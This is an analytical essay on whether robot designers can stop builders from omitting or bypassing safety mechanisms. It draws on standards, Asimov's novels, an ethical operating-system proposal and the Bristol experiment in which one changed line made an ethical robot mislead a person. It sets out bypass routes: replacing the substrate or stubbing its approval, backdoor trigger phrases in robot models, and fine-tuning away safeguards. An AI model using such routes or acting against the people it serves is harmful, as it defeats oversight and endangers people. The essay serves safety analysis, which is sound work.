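# Can a robot's designers make its safety mechanisms impossible for builders to leave out?

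## Designers, builders and the ways a safety mechanism is lost

The people who design a robot are often not the people who build it. One firm writes the specification, a contract factory assembles the units, a workshop later replaces a worn arm, and a competitor may buy a unit, take it apart and sell copies. Any of them can leave out a safety mechanism, on purpose or without noticing. Designers have long hoped to prevent this by hiding the mechanism or making the rest of the machine depend on it. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots this kind of protection, so that leaving out their safety rules would take fifty years. Researchers have since proposed or tried similar protections in robot software, chips and trained AI models.

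Design and building are commonly split between different parties, and the law allows for this. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, the "manufacturer" may be a firm that has others design or make the product and sells it under its own name. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) treats the safety of an installed robot as a matter of cooperation between designers, manufacturers, suppliers and integrators, who fit a robot into a particular workplace. Two terms cover most of these roles here. The *designer* is whoever specifies the robot and wants the safety mechanism kept, and the *builder* is whoever makes, copies, repairs or alters the units.

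### A robot that stops for people

For example, a small engineering firm might design a robot that lifts crates from a pallet to a shelf, and a factory abroad might build it. A laser scanner on the base measures the distance to the nearest person. A controller compares that distance with a stored minimum and, if it is smaller, cuts the motors and closes the brakes. A *safety mechanism* is any part, program or trained behaviour meant to prevent harm. In this robot, it consists of the scanner, the comparison and the stop command. The brakes are a mixed case, because they also hold the crate up when the motors are off.

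Engineers call this arrangement speed and separation monitoring. The stored minimum has to cover four things:

- the ground the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes
- the ground the robot covers before it starts to brake
- the robot's braking distance
- a margin for how far a hand can reach in before the scanner registers it, and for errors in the measured positions

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, the controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes need 0.4 seconds. The person covers 0.8 metres, the arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.2 metres during it, and with a margin of 0.2 metres the minimum comes to 1.3 metres. (The figures are invented, but the sum is the one engineers do.)

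A safety mechanism can be lost in several ways. *Omission* means never installing it, as when the factory ships the robot without a scanner and with a program that does not require one. *Removal* means taking it out. A warehouse technician might unscrew the scanner because the robot stops forty times a shift. *Bypass* means leaving it in place but making it ineffective. The technician might change the stored minimum distance from 1.3 metres to 0.2, and counting the parts would not reveal this change.

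Safety engineers often use one word for both removing a safety mechanism and bypassing it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard on interlocks (switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard), defines "defeat" as any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes the interlock inoperative or bypasses it. This includes unscrewing a switch with an ordinary screwdriver or wrench, and bypassing one with a coin, a spare key, adhesive tape or a bit of wire. Separating removal from bypass helps when asking whether a designer can stop a builder, because an inspector can see a missing part but may not see a changed numerical setting.

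A *replacement build* is a new unit, or a new version of a part, made without the original designer to do the same job. It may keep the safety mechanism, but it can also lose it without anyone changing the mechanism itself. Suppose a workshop fits cheaper brakes that take 0.8 seconds to stop the arm. The same calculation now gives a minimum distance of about 2.1 metres, but the controller is still set to 1.3. The robot then stops too late, even though the scanner and the program both work as designed.

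### What the builder holds

How hard it is to leave out a safety mechanism depends on what the builder has. A contract factory has the full drawings, the parts list and the program it loads into each controller. The drawings show where each part goes and don't have to explain why, but little in the machine can stay hidden from the factory for long. The factory can also leave out the scanner from the first unit onwards.

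A cloner working from a finished robot without its drawings can measure every part and still not know what some of them are for. He therefore has a reason to copy everything, including the safety mechanism, until he looks for ways to cut costs. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) expects mass production to make this kind of study easier, because skilled people will be able to buy robots and reverse engineer their components.

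A repairer has access to one robot and its parts, usually for a few days. Colledanchise gives the example of a household robot that goes to a local shop with a broken arm and comes back with a new arm and a hidden device on its camera. He counts physical access among the largest threats to robots, and says tampering can happen during production, maintenance or use.

An independent maker works only from the idea, building her own robot after seeing a video of one that lifts crates and stops for people. She uses nothing the designer made, so the designer has no way to build a safety mechanism into her robot. It will stop for people only if she decides that it should or someone else requires it.

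These roles can change. A contract factory that runs an extra shift and sells the units itself still has the designer's drawings, but it now has the same motives as a cloner. Firms can also leave out a safety mechanism by accident. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for industrial robots before installation, treats the bare robot as partly completed machinery. It allows the safety functions that let the robot work beside people to be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device such as a scanner, or combine the two, so each firm could assume that another is fitting the device.

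### When the mechanism is a trained behaviour

The scanner is a distinct physical part, but in newer robots the decision to stop may come from a trained model. The European Union already lists software and machine-learning components among its examples of safety components. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match what the trainer wants, so no engineer writes a line of code telling the robot to stop for people.

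An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A builder who wants the lifting robot to handle a new sort of crate can fine-tune the model on examples of such crates. This may change weights that the stopping behaviour depends on, even if the builder didn't mean to affect it. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort someone who has the whole model or device needs to undo a safeguard. A safeguard is much harder to protect from such a person than from a customer who can only press buttons.

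Trained models also lengthen the chain of builders. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that robot makers frequently start from a large language or vision model trained on internet data, and often cannot see everything that went into it. The firm that designs the lifting robot is then also a builder, because it builds on someone else's model. It may inherit a *backdoor*, a hidden function in a program or model that acts when a secret condition is met. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" switches off the robot's safety behaviour. A designer could in principle use the same method to hide a function that protects people.

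### Four things a designer can try

A designer can protect the mechanism by hiding it. This may work through *obscurity*, because the builder does not know where the mechanism is or how it works, or through *intricacy*, because the design is too complicated to change without breaking it. Colledanchise recommends a mild form of hiding for robot software, in which users are not allowed to view or modify the protective behaviours.

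The designer can make the safety mechanism *structurally essential*, meaning that the machine cannot do its ordinary work without it. The lifting robot's brakes come close to this, because a robot without them drops its crates. The robot lifts just as well without its scanner, so the scanner is not structurally essential.

The designer can withhold a key or a part. The controller might start only after the designer's server sends it a code for that particular unit. Or the builder might never receive the model. Sinha and colleagues note that many robot models are too large to run on the robot, so the robot connects to them over a network.

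Finally, the designer, a buyer or a regulator can check the finished robots from the outside. An inspector pushes a dummy towards the robot at walking pace and measures where the arm stops. The builder only has to provide access to the robot. Of the four approaches, this is the only one that applies directly to an independent maker who uses none of the designer's parts.

Ordinary safety parts are far from structurally essential, and European Union law reflects this in its definition of a "safety component". The term covers parts sold separately to perform a safety function, and one criterion is that the machine can work without the part or with a normal part in its place. Devices that detect people are among the law's listed examples, so a builder can, almost by definition, leave out a scanner that a supplier sells on its own. The same law also requires the control system to make the machine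 depend on such devices. If a component of a protective device is absent or fails, the machine must not start, or its moving parts must stop. This should hinder a technician who removes the scanner, but it does much less to stop the factory from leaving it out, because the factory also loads the program that checks for it.

### Impossible, too costly, or detectable

People who say a safety mechanism "can't be removed" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

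The boldest claim is that removal is impossible. It covers every builder, including those who have not tried yet and those with methods nobody has thought of. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that watching a system fail shows it is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. Ten years without a removal may therefore mean that nobody can do it, or only that nobody has done it yet.

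A more modest claim is that removing a safety mechanism costs more than it is worth. The European Union has a similar requirement, that guards and protective devices "not be easy to by-pass". ISO grades coded interlock parts by the number of different codes (fewer than ten is low, more than a thousand is high), because more codes make a substitute harder to find. It also has a clause on designing machines so that people have less reason to defeat the interlock. Whether the claim holds depends on the builder. Suppose that working out how to run the lifting robot without its scanner costs 200,000 euros, once, and that each unit built without one saves 150 euros. A cloner who sells 500 units saves 75,000 euros, which is less than he spent, but a factory that makes 10,000 units saves 1.5 million. A repairer with a single robot would save too little to justify working out the method, but could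 use it if the factory's engineer had put it online.

The claim may instead be only that someone can detect the removal afterwards. The European Union requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not, and to keep for five years a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. These records help only if somebody reads them and can act on what they find. They do little about omission, since a factory that leaves out the scanner can leave out the log as well.

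A single working robot with its scanner removed disproves the claim that removal is impossible. The claim that removal is expensive may still hold if the job took a skilled team a year, and the claim that it can be detected may still hold if an inspector spotted the change the next morning.

All three concern the mechanism and what builders can do to it, but the warehouse owner who has just taken delivery has to decide whether to let people walk near the robot. She needs *assurance*, which is justified confidence, open to checking, that this unit has the mechanism and that it works. A mechanism can be present and working while nobody outside the design firm has any grounds to believe so. Software engineers set out assurance in a format called an assurance case. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a case as claims that can be evaluated as true or false, objective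 evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. For the lifting robot, the top claim would be that the arm stops before it reaches a person. The smaller claims under it would be that the scanner is present and detects people at 1.3 metres, that the stored minimum is correct, and that the brakes act within 0.4 seconds, each supported by a measurement.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

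The evidence on whether designers can bind builders comes in very different kinds. A story can set out what the idea would require and whether it is coherent, but it is not evidence that anyone could build such a thing. A software proposal shows that someone can specify the mechanism in detail, and a laboratory experiment shows how it behaved in one set-up, with the interference that the experimenters thought of. A mathematical proof covers more, but only builders who fit its assumptions. *The HACMS program*, an account of work on provably correct software, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) that came with a proof of correctness. Random testing still found bugs in it, all of them in places that the proof had taken for granted. Attacks on AI models and chips are most informative when they succeed, because one success shows that removal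 is possible and roughly what it takes, whereas a failure is evidence only about those attackers and their resources. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws the general lesson, with reference to Popper's account of science, that security claims have to advance by counterexample. An engineering calculation can show that a given part cannot exceed a certain force or speed whatever program runs on it, but a builder can escape that limit by replacing the part. Only the record of machines in service shows what people with real deadlines do to safety mechanisms, and it is patchy, since a bypass that hurt nobody may never be reported.

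## Asimov's claim that leaving out the safety rules would take fifty years

The fifty-year figure comes from *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Isaac Asimov's detective novel set roughly three thousand years in the future. Someone has shot a roboticist, and the detective, Elijah Baley, suspects a robot. Anthony Gerrigel, the expert he consults, dismisses the idea because every robot has the First Law, which forbids it to kill. Baley then asks why nobody could have built a robot without the First Law.

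Asimov worked out three such laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and used them in most of his robot stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey people, unless an order would break the First. The Third makes it protect itself, unless that would break either of the others. In the stories the Laws are part of the robot's "positronic brain", a fictional device whose workings Asimov left vague.

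### Gerrigel's argument

Gerrigel says that designing a new type of robot brain, even one with only minor innovations, can take the whole research staff of a moderately sized factory up to a year. Baley finds this plausible because he once visited a robot factory and saw its library of long films, each holding the mathematical analysis of a single type of brain. The work would take far longer if the designers had to start from nothing instead of elaborating on an existing standard theory of such circuits.

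The standard theory includes the Three Laws among its basic assumptions, so anyone who wants a brain without the Laws has to start from a different theory. Gerrigel estimates that it would take fifty years to develop one and use it to produce robots like the current models.

So Gerrigel is claiming only that leaving out the rules would take too long. Baley objects that people have been building robots for several thousand years, and asks whether nobody in that time had fifty years to spare. Gerrigel grants that some did, but says it is "not the sort of work that anyone would care to do". Baley doubts this, because he thinks people are curious enough to try anything. Gerrigel answers that they haven't tried this, which he attributes to a "Frankenstein complex", a widespread fear of robots that turn on their makers. As far as he knows, not even the theory for a robot without the rules exists.

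This answer requires the chance of anyone finishing the project to be very low. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1 per cent in any decade. Over 3,000 years, the chance that nobody ever finishes it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. To give Gerrigel a three-in-four chance of being right, the figure has to stay at about 0.1 per cent per decade across Earth and the fifty other planets that people have settled by then. A single success could also remove the obstacle for everyone else, because the group could publish its theory and the next builder would again need only a year.

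### What the argument needs

Gerrigel's conclusion depends on four conditions:

- All builders work from one body of theory.
- Nobody has a quick independent route to a working brain.
- Nobody can take the Laws out of the theory and keep the rest.
- Hardly anyone wants a robot without the Laws badly enough to pay for the work.

Asimov could make all four true by writing them down. For a real machine, somebody has to check.

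Sinha and colleagues point out that many robot makers start from the same kinds of large trained model. A firm that refused to use any of them would have a lot of work to do, so a designer who could put a safety rule into that common base would reach many builders at once. But the base contains nothing like the Three Laws, and the methods for training a model work much the same whatever the trainer wants from it. Developers usually train for general ability first and add rules about harm afterwards, and researchers are still working out how to add them reliably. Leaving the rules out is therefore less work than putting them in, which is the reverse of Gerrigel's situation.

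Most of the argument depends on whether the Laws can be separated from the rest of the design, and Asimov described the connection in more than one way. Gerrigel talks only about designing a new brain, and he claims that leaving out the Laws would take a great deal of work. In "Robbie", the first of the robot stories, a character claims that a finished robot would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law, which would make the Law structurally essential. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a theory might have the Laws in its assumptions and still produce brains that a technician could damage in a way that disabled the Laws but left the robot working.

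Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for *IEEE Computer*, reads the stories as a thought experiment in design and asks what the "Robbie" claim would require. He proposes a higher-level controller that detects when the robot might break a Law and then reports the problem or shuts the robot down. He thinks this might strain both the technology and the science behind it. A builder could also leave out the controller itself. Clarke comes closest to describing real inseparability when he remarks that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with effects scattered across the system.

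How long an independent route takes depends on where one starts counting. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, and such networks came to dominate AI only in the 2010s, so fifty years is a plausible estimate for a first theory. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017, and products built on it were in wide public use about five years later. Someone replacing a theory also has working machines to study, which the first inventors lacked. A minor variation on an existing model, which takes Gerrigel's factory a year, can now take about a night.

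Clarke judges from software's first fifty years that repeatedly modifying an existing program is at least ten times harder than writing a new one for the same job. If so, a design too intricate to alter may lead the builder to build a replacement. Clarke gives no measurements to support this judgement, and it fits trained models poorly, because fine-tuning a model usually costs far less than training another from scratch.

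Asimov closed off other routes by commercial means. Clarke notes that the manufacturer in the short stories only leases its robots, so it can withdraw old models after at most 25 years. That leaves little room for cloners and repairers. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), the designer of the most advanced robots refuses to share his theory. When one of these robots suffers a fatal mental breakdown, he becomes the obvious suspect because nobody else knows enough to have caused it. His secrecy prevents everyone but him from defeating the safeguards.

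Gerrigel may be right that there is little demand for a robot that is free to kill, although in the real world some capable and very rich people are keen to build AI systems without other people's rules, partly for the sake of doing it. A more common wish is for a robot that stops less often. The warehouse technician who unscrews the scanner wants this and has no objection to safety, but Gerrigel never considers customers like him.

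### Getting round the Laws without a new theory

Asimov had already written about such a customer in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Researchers at a station on an asteroid work in gamma radiation for periods too short to harm them, but the radiation ruins positronic brains, and the station's robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue people who are in no danger. The manufacturer therefore supplies robots with only the first half of the First Law, which doesn't require fifty years of work on a new theory. These robots may not injure a human being, but they may stand by while one comes to harm.

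Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains that such a robot could kill by dropping a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight before it hurt anyone. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, and the shortened Law would allow this. The Frankenstein complex doesn't prevent any of this. The company fears a public outcry if people learn that such robots exist, so it has a strong reason to keep them secret.

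One of the modified robots is then told to get lost, takes the order literally, and hides in a room with 62 others that look exactly like it. Calvin interviews them one at a time but can't identify it. To find it, she stages an accident, putting herself in danger after making the robots believe that radiation would destroy them before they could reach her. Only the modified robot moves, because it has learned at the station to tell harmless infrared rays from gamma rays and the others have not.

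So the test that finally worked detected a difference in training, not the missing half of the Law. A robot with the same shortened Law but without that training would have stayed in its seat with the rest. An inspector of real robots faces the same difficulty when an altered robot behaves normally in every situation she thinks to try.

A defender of Gerrigel could reply that "Little Lost Robot" takes place in the early days of robots, thousands of years before he speaks. Asimov's own position shifted in a similar way, from presenting the Laws as carefully engineered safeguards in his early stories to presenting them as part of the mathematics in later ones. On this reading, the Laws became hard to leave out because so much later work depended on them. This process is plausible, and it is probably the most useful idea in the argument for a real designer. A rule that is adopted early and that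 other people build on may become harder to drop every year, but something else has to keep it in place while it is still easy to drop.

The reply doesn't cover *Robots and Empire* (1985), which takes place after Gerrigel's time. Robots on the planet Solaria have all Three Laws but define a human being as someone who speaks with a Solarian accent, so they can attack any other visitor without breaking a Law. This requires no change to the standard theory or to the wording of any Law. In the same novel, a character worries that the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". In *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958), a robot's master, who comes from a society of uniformly tall people, persuades it that a very short man is not human, without anyone having to alter the robot.

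The same method works on the crate-lifting robot. Suppose its program ignores any object narrower than 5 centimetres, so that loose straps don't keep stopping it, and a builder raises the limit to 20. The scanner, the minimum distance of 1.3 metres and the stop command are still there, but the program now ignores a human leg. Small changes like this can have large effects. Researchers have made a real helper robot act against the person it served by changing one line of its program.

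The killer in *The Caves of Steel*, Baley's police commissioner, uses an ordinary, unaltered robot. He orders it to carry the weapon across open country, where few people from Earth would dare to walk, and hands the weapon back to it after the murder. He never tells the robot what the weapon is for, so the robot breaks no Law. Clarke cites a similar case from another of the stories, in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it. Even if Gerrigel is right about everything, he has shown only that every robot has the First Law, and people can still use such robots to kill.

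### Clarke on altered Laws and on audit

Clarke goes much further, concluding that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they started from, and that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. That may be true, but the stories can't establish it. Asimov needed plots, and he said himself that the Laws had just enough ambiguity to supply them. Since he was looking for ways the Laws could fail, the number of failures in his stories is little evidence of how often real rules would fail.

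Gerrigel infers that every robot is safe from the difficulty of developing a new theory. The Solarian definition of a human being, though fictional, shows that this does not follow, whether or not anyone ever builds a positronic brain. His argument also helps identify the conditions under which leaving out the safety rules would be difficult, but it gives no reason to think that any actual robot meets them.

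In his remarks on audit, Clarke points out that a novelist only has to declare that the Laws are in the brain, while anyone who applied such rules to real robots would need ways to prevent, detect and deal with faulty or altered versions, whether the changes were deliberate or accidental. He cites "Little Lost Robot" to show how risky a partly implemented Law can be, and also warns of backdoors and similar tricks in a robot's program. He wants a second layer of controls to check that the first is working, and laws that settle in advance who is liable for harm. For complex systems that have to work against an enemy or a competitor, he considers effective compliance tests impossible to devise, and he expects the problem to get worse once robots design and build other robots.

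He also tries to repair the Laws. He argues that the robots' behaviour in the stories makes sense only if they follow further rules that Asimov never wrote down. One is a "Meta-Law", under which a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. Another is a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to help design or manufacture any robot that is not subject to them. The second comes close to what a designer would want, because each generation of robots would pass the Laws on to the next.

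Both rules bind only robots that already have them, so a factory with human workers, or with robots that never had the Laws, could leave out the Procreation Law along with the rest. Clarke accepts that human manufacturers would also have to be legally barred from making robots without the Laws. Such a ban would hardly be needed if leaving the Laws out really took fifty years. With a ban, the protection depends on whether anyone inspects the factories.

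## Safety checks in robot software: a proposal and an experiment

Clarke's extra controller, which would shut the robot down if it detected a breach of the Laws, is one version of an idea that roboticists have since developed further. A program checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks the harmful ones. If every command must pass this check to reach the motors, a builder who wants a working robot might have to keep it. One pair of researchers has proposed such a check for every robot's operating system. Another pair built one for a small humanoid robot, then changed a single line of it to see what the robot would do.

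### A check beneath all the other software

A robot's operating system runs the robot's other programs and passes their commands to the motors. If the rules about harm are in one of those programs, someone can delete it without disturbing the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, call this arrangement "dangerously brittle" and want to move the rules into the operating system.

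They make their case with a story set in 2084. A hospital company buys an "empathy" module from a start-up and adds it to the robots that nurse its dying patients. One robot looks after a man with leukaemia, whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot comes across his recording of a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the empathy module recommends doing the same. The start-up had neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethics into its module, and the hospital company's chief robotics officer had approved it as harmless. The operating system has a few rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun at someone, but selling drugs breaks none of them.

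In a shorter story, terrorists steal a NATO robot and remove its ethical controls, which are excellent but all run above the operating system.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the world of these stories Future 1. In Future 2, the operating system contains an "ethical substrate", a reasoning system that has to approve every action the robot plans, including actions from modules added later. They require every robot operating system to have such a substrate between all higher-level software and the robot's sensors and motors, even when that software has ethical rules of its own. Ideally, the substrate would also certify that adding, deleting or updating a module does not violate a minimal set of ethical conditions.

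In the crate-lifting robot, the substrate would sit between the program that plans the lifts and the motors that move the arm. A builder could install a new program for another kind of crate, but that program couldn't move the arm without the substrate's approval.

### Modules that are safe alone and unsafe together

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use standard deontic logic, a simple logic of duties, to show how the substrate could work. It adds an operator, Ob, to ordinary logic, and Ob(p) means "p is obligatory". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and optional if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. If p is obligatory and logically implies q, then q is obligatory too. The logic has known paradoxes, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat it only as a first approximation.

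Each module comes with four lists: what it treats as obligatory, what as optional, what as forbidden, and its knowledge and abilities. In Future 1, a checker combines each module's lists separately with the robot's general knowledge and looks for a contradiction. In Future 2, the checker combines all the modules' lists with the duties and prohibitions that apply to the whole robot, and looks for a contradiction anywhere among them.

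Their worked example returns to the poor patient. An information-gathering module has recorded that he needs money and that the robot has no legal way of earning any. The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of his needs. The robot's general knowledge includes four further statements:

- Taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money.
- Giving money requires having money.
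- Having money requires either selling drugs or doing some other, legal work.
- Selling drugs is illegal.

The robot's designers have also forbidden it to do anything illegal.

Both modules pass when the checker tests them separately. The empathy module's lists don't mention money, so they imply nothing about earning it. The information module's lists do mention money, but they contain no prohibition, and the separate check leaves out the ban that covers the whole robot. When the checker combines everything, a contradiction follows in a few steps. The robot must take care of a patient who needs money, so it must give him some, so it must have some. It can't earn money legally, so it must sell drugs, which is illegal and therefore forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave these statements to SNARK, an automated theorem prover, which found the contradiction.

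If the contradiction appears while someone is installing a module, the substrate can reject the module. Otherwise, it would look for the smallest set of changes that makes the combined statements consistent, then carry those changes back into the affected modules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe this last step only as the reverse of producing the lists. It would be hard to do with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "selling drugs is illegal".

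The combined check would be useful after the workshop has fitted the lifting robot with slower brakes. Each part would pass a check on its own, but the combined check would find that the stored minimum distance is too short for these brakes, and it could keep the robot from starting. This would catch an innocent mistake that the repairer would have fixed if he had known about it.

But the check is only as reliable as the lists. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work in any way inside, even choosing by "throwing darts at a wall", provided that it comes with the lists. A supplier could defeat the check without altering the substrate, for example by declaring a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for brakes that take 0.8. The substrate also can't detect a conflict with a robot-wide rule that nobody wrote down. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to write out all the common-sense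 rules that a household robot needs, such as not leaving a blanket on a heater or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

### A thief who installs another operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare ethical controls in high-level software to the speed limiter in a car. A car that protected its occupants perfectly below a certain speed would be worth having, but much less so if the owner could disable the limiter and still drive normally. Owners can do this with many limiters and can find instructions online. People will presumably work harder to remove the controls on a military robot, since they would gain far more than the ability to drive fast.

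The comparison is apt, but it also counts against their remedy. In modern cars the limiter is usually part of the software in the engine's control computer, so it sits at a low level, between the pedal and the engine. People remove it by loading a modified version of that software. The car runs just as well afterwards because nothing else in the engine depends on the limiter, so putting it at a low level did not make it structurally essential.

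The same problem affects their claim about the stolen robot. They write that in Future 2, the trivial re-engineering that the terrorists carried out is "simply not possible". This is true if it means only that deleting a high-level module is no longer enough. But the terrorists have the whole robot. They can switch it off, take out the storage drive, erase it and install an operating system that has no substrate. The substrate would have vetted this change if someone had made it through the running system, but it can't vet changes while the robot is off.

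How much work this takes depends on the hardware. The new operating system needs drivers, the small programs that turn a command such as "bend the elbow" into electrical signals for a particular motor. Writing them for an unusual military robot might take a skilled team months, but the thief can often download drivers for a robot built from common parts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord liken their imagined operating system to the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that anyone may copy and edit. If the substrate were part of something like ROS, a builder could delete it from the published source code and install the edited version.

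The builder may not have to replace the operating system. The rest of the software needs only approval from the substrate, and a few lines of code that approve everything would provide it. The robot would move and see as before. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the hardware run only software that she had signed. The protection would then come from the chips and their keys, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not discuss.

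They do want a mathematical proof that the substrate works as intended, and are encouraged by researchers who have proved such things about the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Such a proof would be valuable against bugs, but it would apply only to the software the researchers analysed, and the thief is running different software. It would also be difficult to produce, because very few people are trained to verify software and the substrate's logic would be unusually complex. The American defence research agency DARPA was so short of such people that it was trying to turn parts of the work into computer games for the public.

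So the substrate would protect against hospital staff who add and delete modules, suppliers who never thought about ethics, and a repairer who can change a part but not an operating system. It would slow down a capable thief, but nobody has measured by how much. It wouldn't stop a contract factory that loads its own software into every unit, or an independent maker who writes her own, because, like Gerrigel's standard theory, it works only on people who build on it. The requirement is that *every* robot operating system must have a substrate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't say who would make the developers of those systems comply.

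They were also unable to try the proposal because, as they admit, their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the level of the operating system. They also admit that high-level modules, even perfect ones, have little power if someone disconnects them. Instead, they used four reasoning layers for a research robot platform called DIARC. A fast, shallow layer checks the situation first. If it finds an ethical question, it passes the matter to a layer that looks for similar past decisions, and from there to two slower layers with richer logics. They acknowledge that this falls short of their own requirement, because DIARC consults the layers only in situations that seem ethically charged. The drug-selling example shows that the combined check can find one conflict in a handful of statements, but it doesn't test whether the check would stay in place if a builder tried to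 remove it.

### Two robots and two buttons

Vanderelst and Winfield, then at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, had a working safety check on real robots and could change it as they liked. Their paper *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) starts with the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and takes bets on which cup it is under. They imagine a robot assistant with X-ray vision that points to the right cup whenever its owner is about to choose a wrong one.

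In the laboratory, two marked positions on the floor of a 3-by-2.5-metre arena represented the cups. The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. The red one played the person and walked towards one of the two positions, or "buttons", without knowing which was correct. The blue one played the assistant, and the experimenters told it which position was correct at the start of each trial.

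The assistant had an "Ethical Layer", a program separate from its ordinary controller. About once a second, the layer evaluated five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It assumed that the person was heading for the button closest to her direction of travel, that she would go wherever the assistant pointed, and that both robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

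The layer then gave each predicted outcome a score, using this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the wrong button and where the person ends up. The score is close to 0 if she ends up on the wrong button, 0.5 if she is 25 centimetres from it, and above 0.97 if she is 60 centimetres away or more. The layer calculated a second score in the same way for the assistant's own position. If the best and worst of the five actions differed by more than 0.2, the layer made the assistant carry out the best one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used the same formula in an earlier study, *An architecture for ethical robots*, and say that they chose the values 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and that others gave similar results.

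Suppose that the buttons are 1.5 metres apart and the assistant is 1 metre from each (these distances are invented). The left-hand button is correct, but the person sets off towards the right-hand one. If the assistant does nothing, she ends up on the wrong button, so d is 0 and the score is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or 0.076. If the assistant points left, she turns round and ends up 1.5 metres from the wrong button, which scores almost exactly 1. The assistant could also walk to the wrong button and, if it got there first, block her half a metre short of it, which scores 0.924. The assistant points left, because that scores highest and beats doing nothing by well over 0.2.

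| Assistant's action | Person's score | Assistant's own score | Person's score with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.076 | 0.999 | −0.076 |
| Walk to left button (correct) | 0.076 | 1.000 | −0.076 |
| Walk to right button (wrong) | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
| Point left | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Point right | 0.076 | 0.999 | −0.076 |

### Changing one line

One line of the program determines which of these scores counts, and in the ethical robot it is the person's. Vanderelst and Winfield changed that line so that the assistant's own score counted instead, which made the robot compete with the person. In the invented case above, the competitive robot would walk to the left button, the only action with a score of 1.000 in its column. In the trials, it went to the correct button whatever the person did, and got in her way if she was heading there too.

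They then changed the line again, putting a minus sign in front of the person's score, so that whichever action left her worst off scored highest. When she headed for the correct button, this aggressive robot pointed to the wrong one and she changed course. When she was already heading for the wrong button, it did nothing. (In the last column of the table, three actions tie for the highest score because all three leave her on the wrong button.) Apart from this line, the code was the same in every trial. They report three runs for each version of the robot and each starting choice.

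The change is so small because most of the Ethical Layer has nothing to do with ethics. To help the person, the layer has to determine where she is going, what would change her mind and which outcome would be bad for her. Someone who wants to harm her needs the same information.

This makes the altered mechanism worse than a missing one. Without the Ethical Layer, a person would have to guess between the two buttons and would be right about half the time. If she trusts the assistant, she wins every time with the ethical one and loses every time with the aggressive one. The lifting robot has a simple version of the same weakness. If a builder reversed the comparison in its controller, the arm would stop when nobody was near and move when somebody was within 1.3 metres.

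Vanderelst and Winfield put all this in a separate layer, although in the earlier study they accept that designers could spread its functions through the rest of the controller, as brains probably do. They chose a separate layer so that engineers could use a standard design on many kinds of robot, check behaviour just before the robot carries it out, and examine the layer without having to understand everything else. But separating the layer also makes it easier for a builder to find and edit. They also saw an advantage in letting different users have different ethical settings. By 2018 they listed adjustable settings among the dangers, because an owner or a support engineer could choose harmful ones, deliberately or by mistake.

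The experiment refutes the idea that a robot able to foresee harm to people must, for that reason, be hard to turn against them. It does not show how hard such a change would be for someone other than Vanderelst and Winfield. They had written the program, so they knew which line to change, and they had done nothing to protect it. A repairer with a finished robot might have only the compiled program, which computers can run but people can hardly read, and would first have to find the right instruction. Vanderelst and Winfield did not ask an outsider to try the change or measure how long it took. A desktop computer controlled both robots over Wi-Fi, so nobody had to break into a robot.

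The harm was also easier to cause than it would be with people. The red robot always went where the blue one pointed, whereas a person who kept losing money on her assistant's advice would stop taking it. The robots were slow, too. In the earlier study, the robot playing the person moved at no more than about 0.03 metres per second, slower than the assistant, to give the assistant more chance to intercept it. A real person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.6 metres between checks, which is more than the lifting robot's safety distance.

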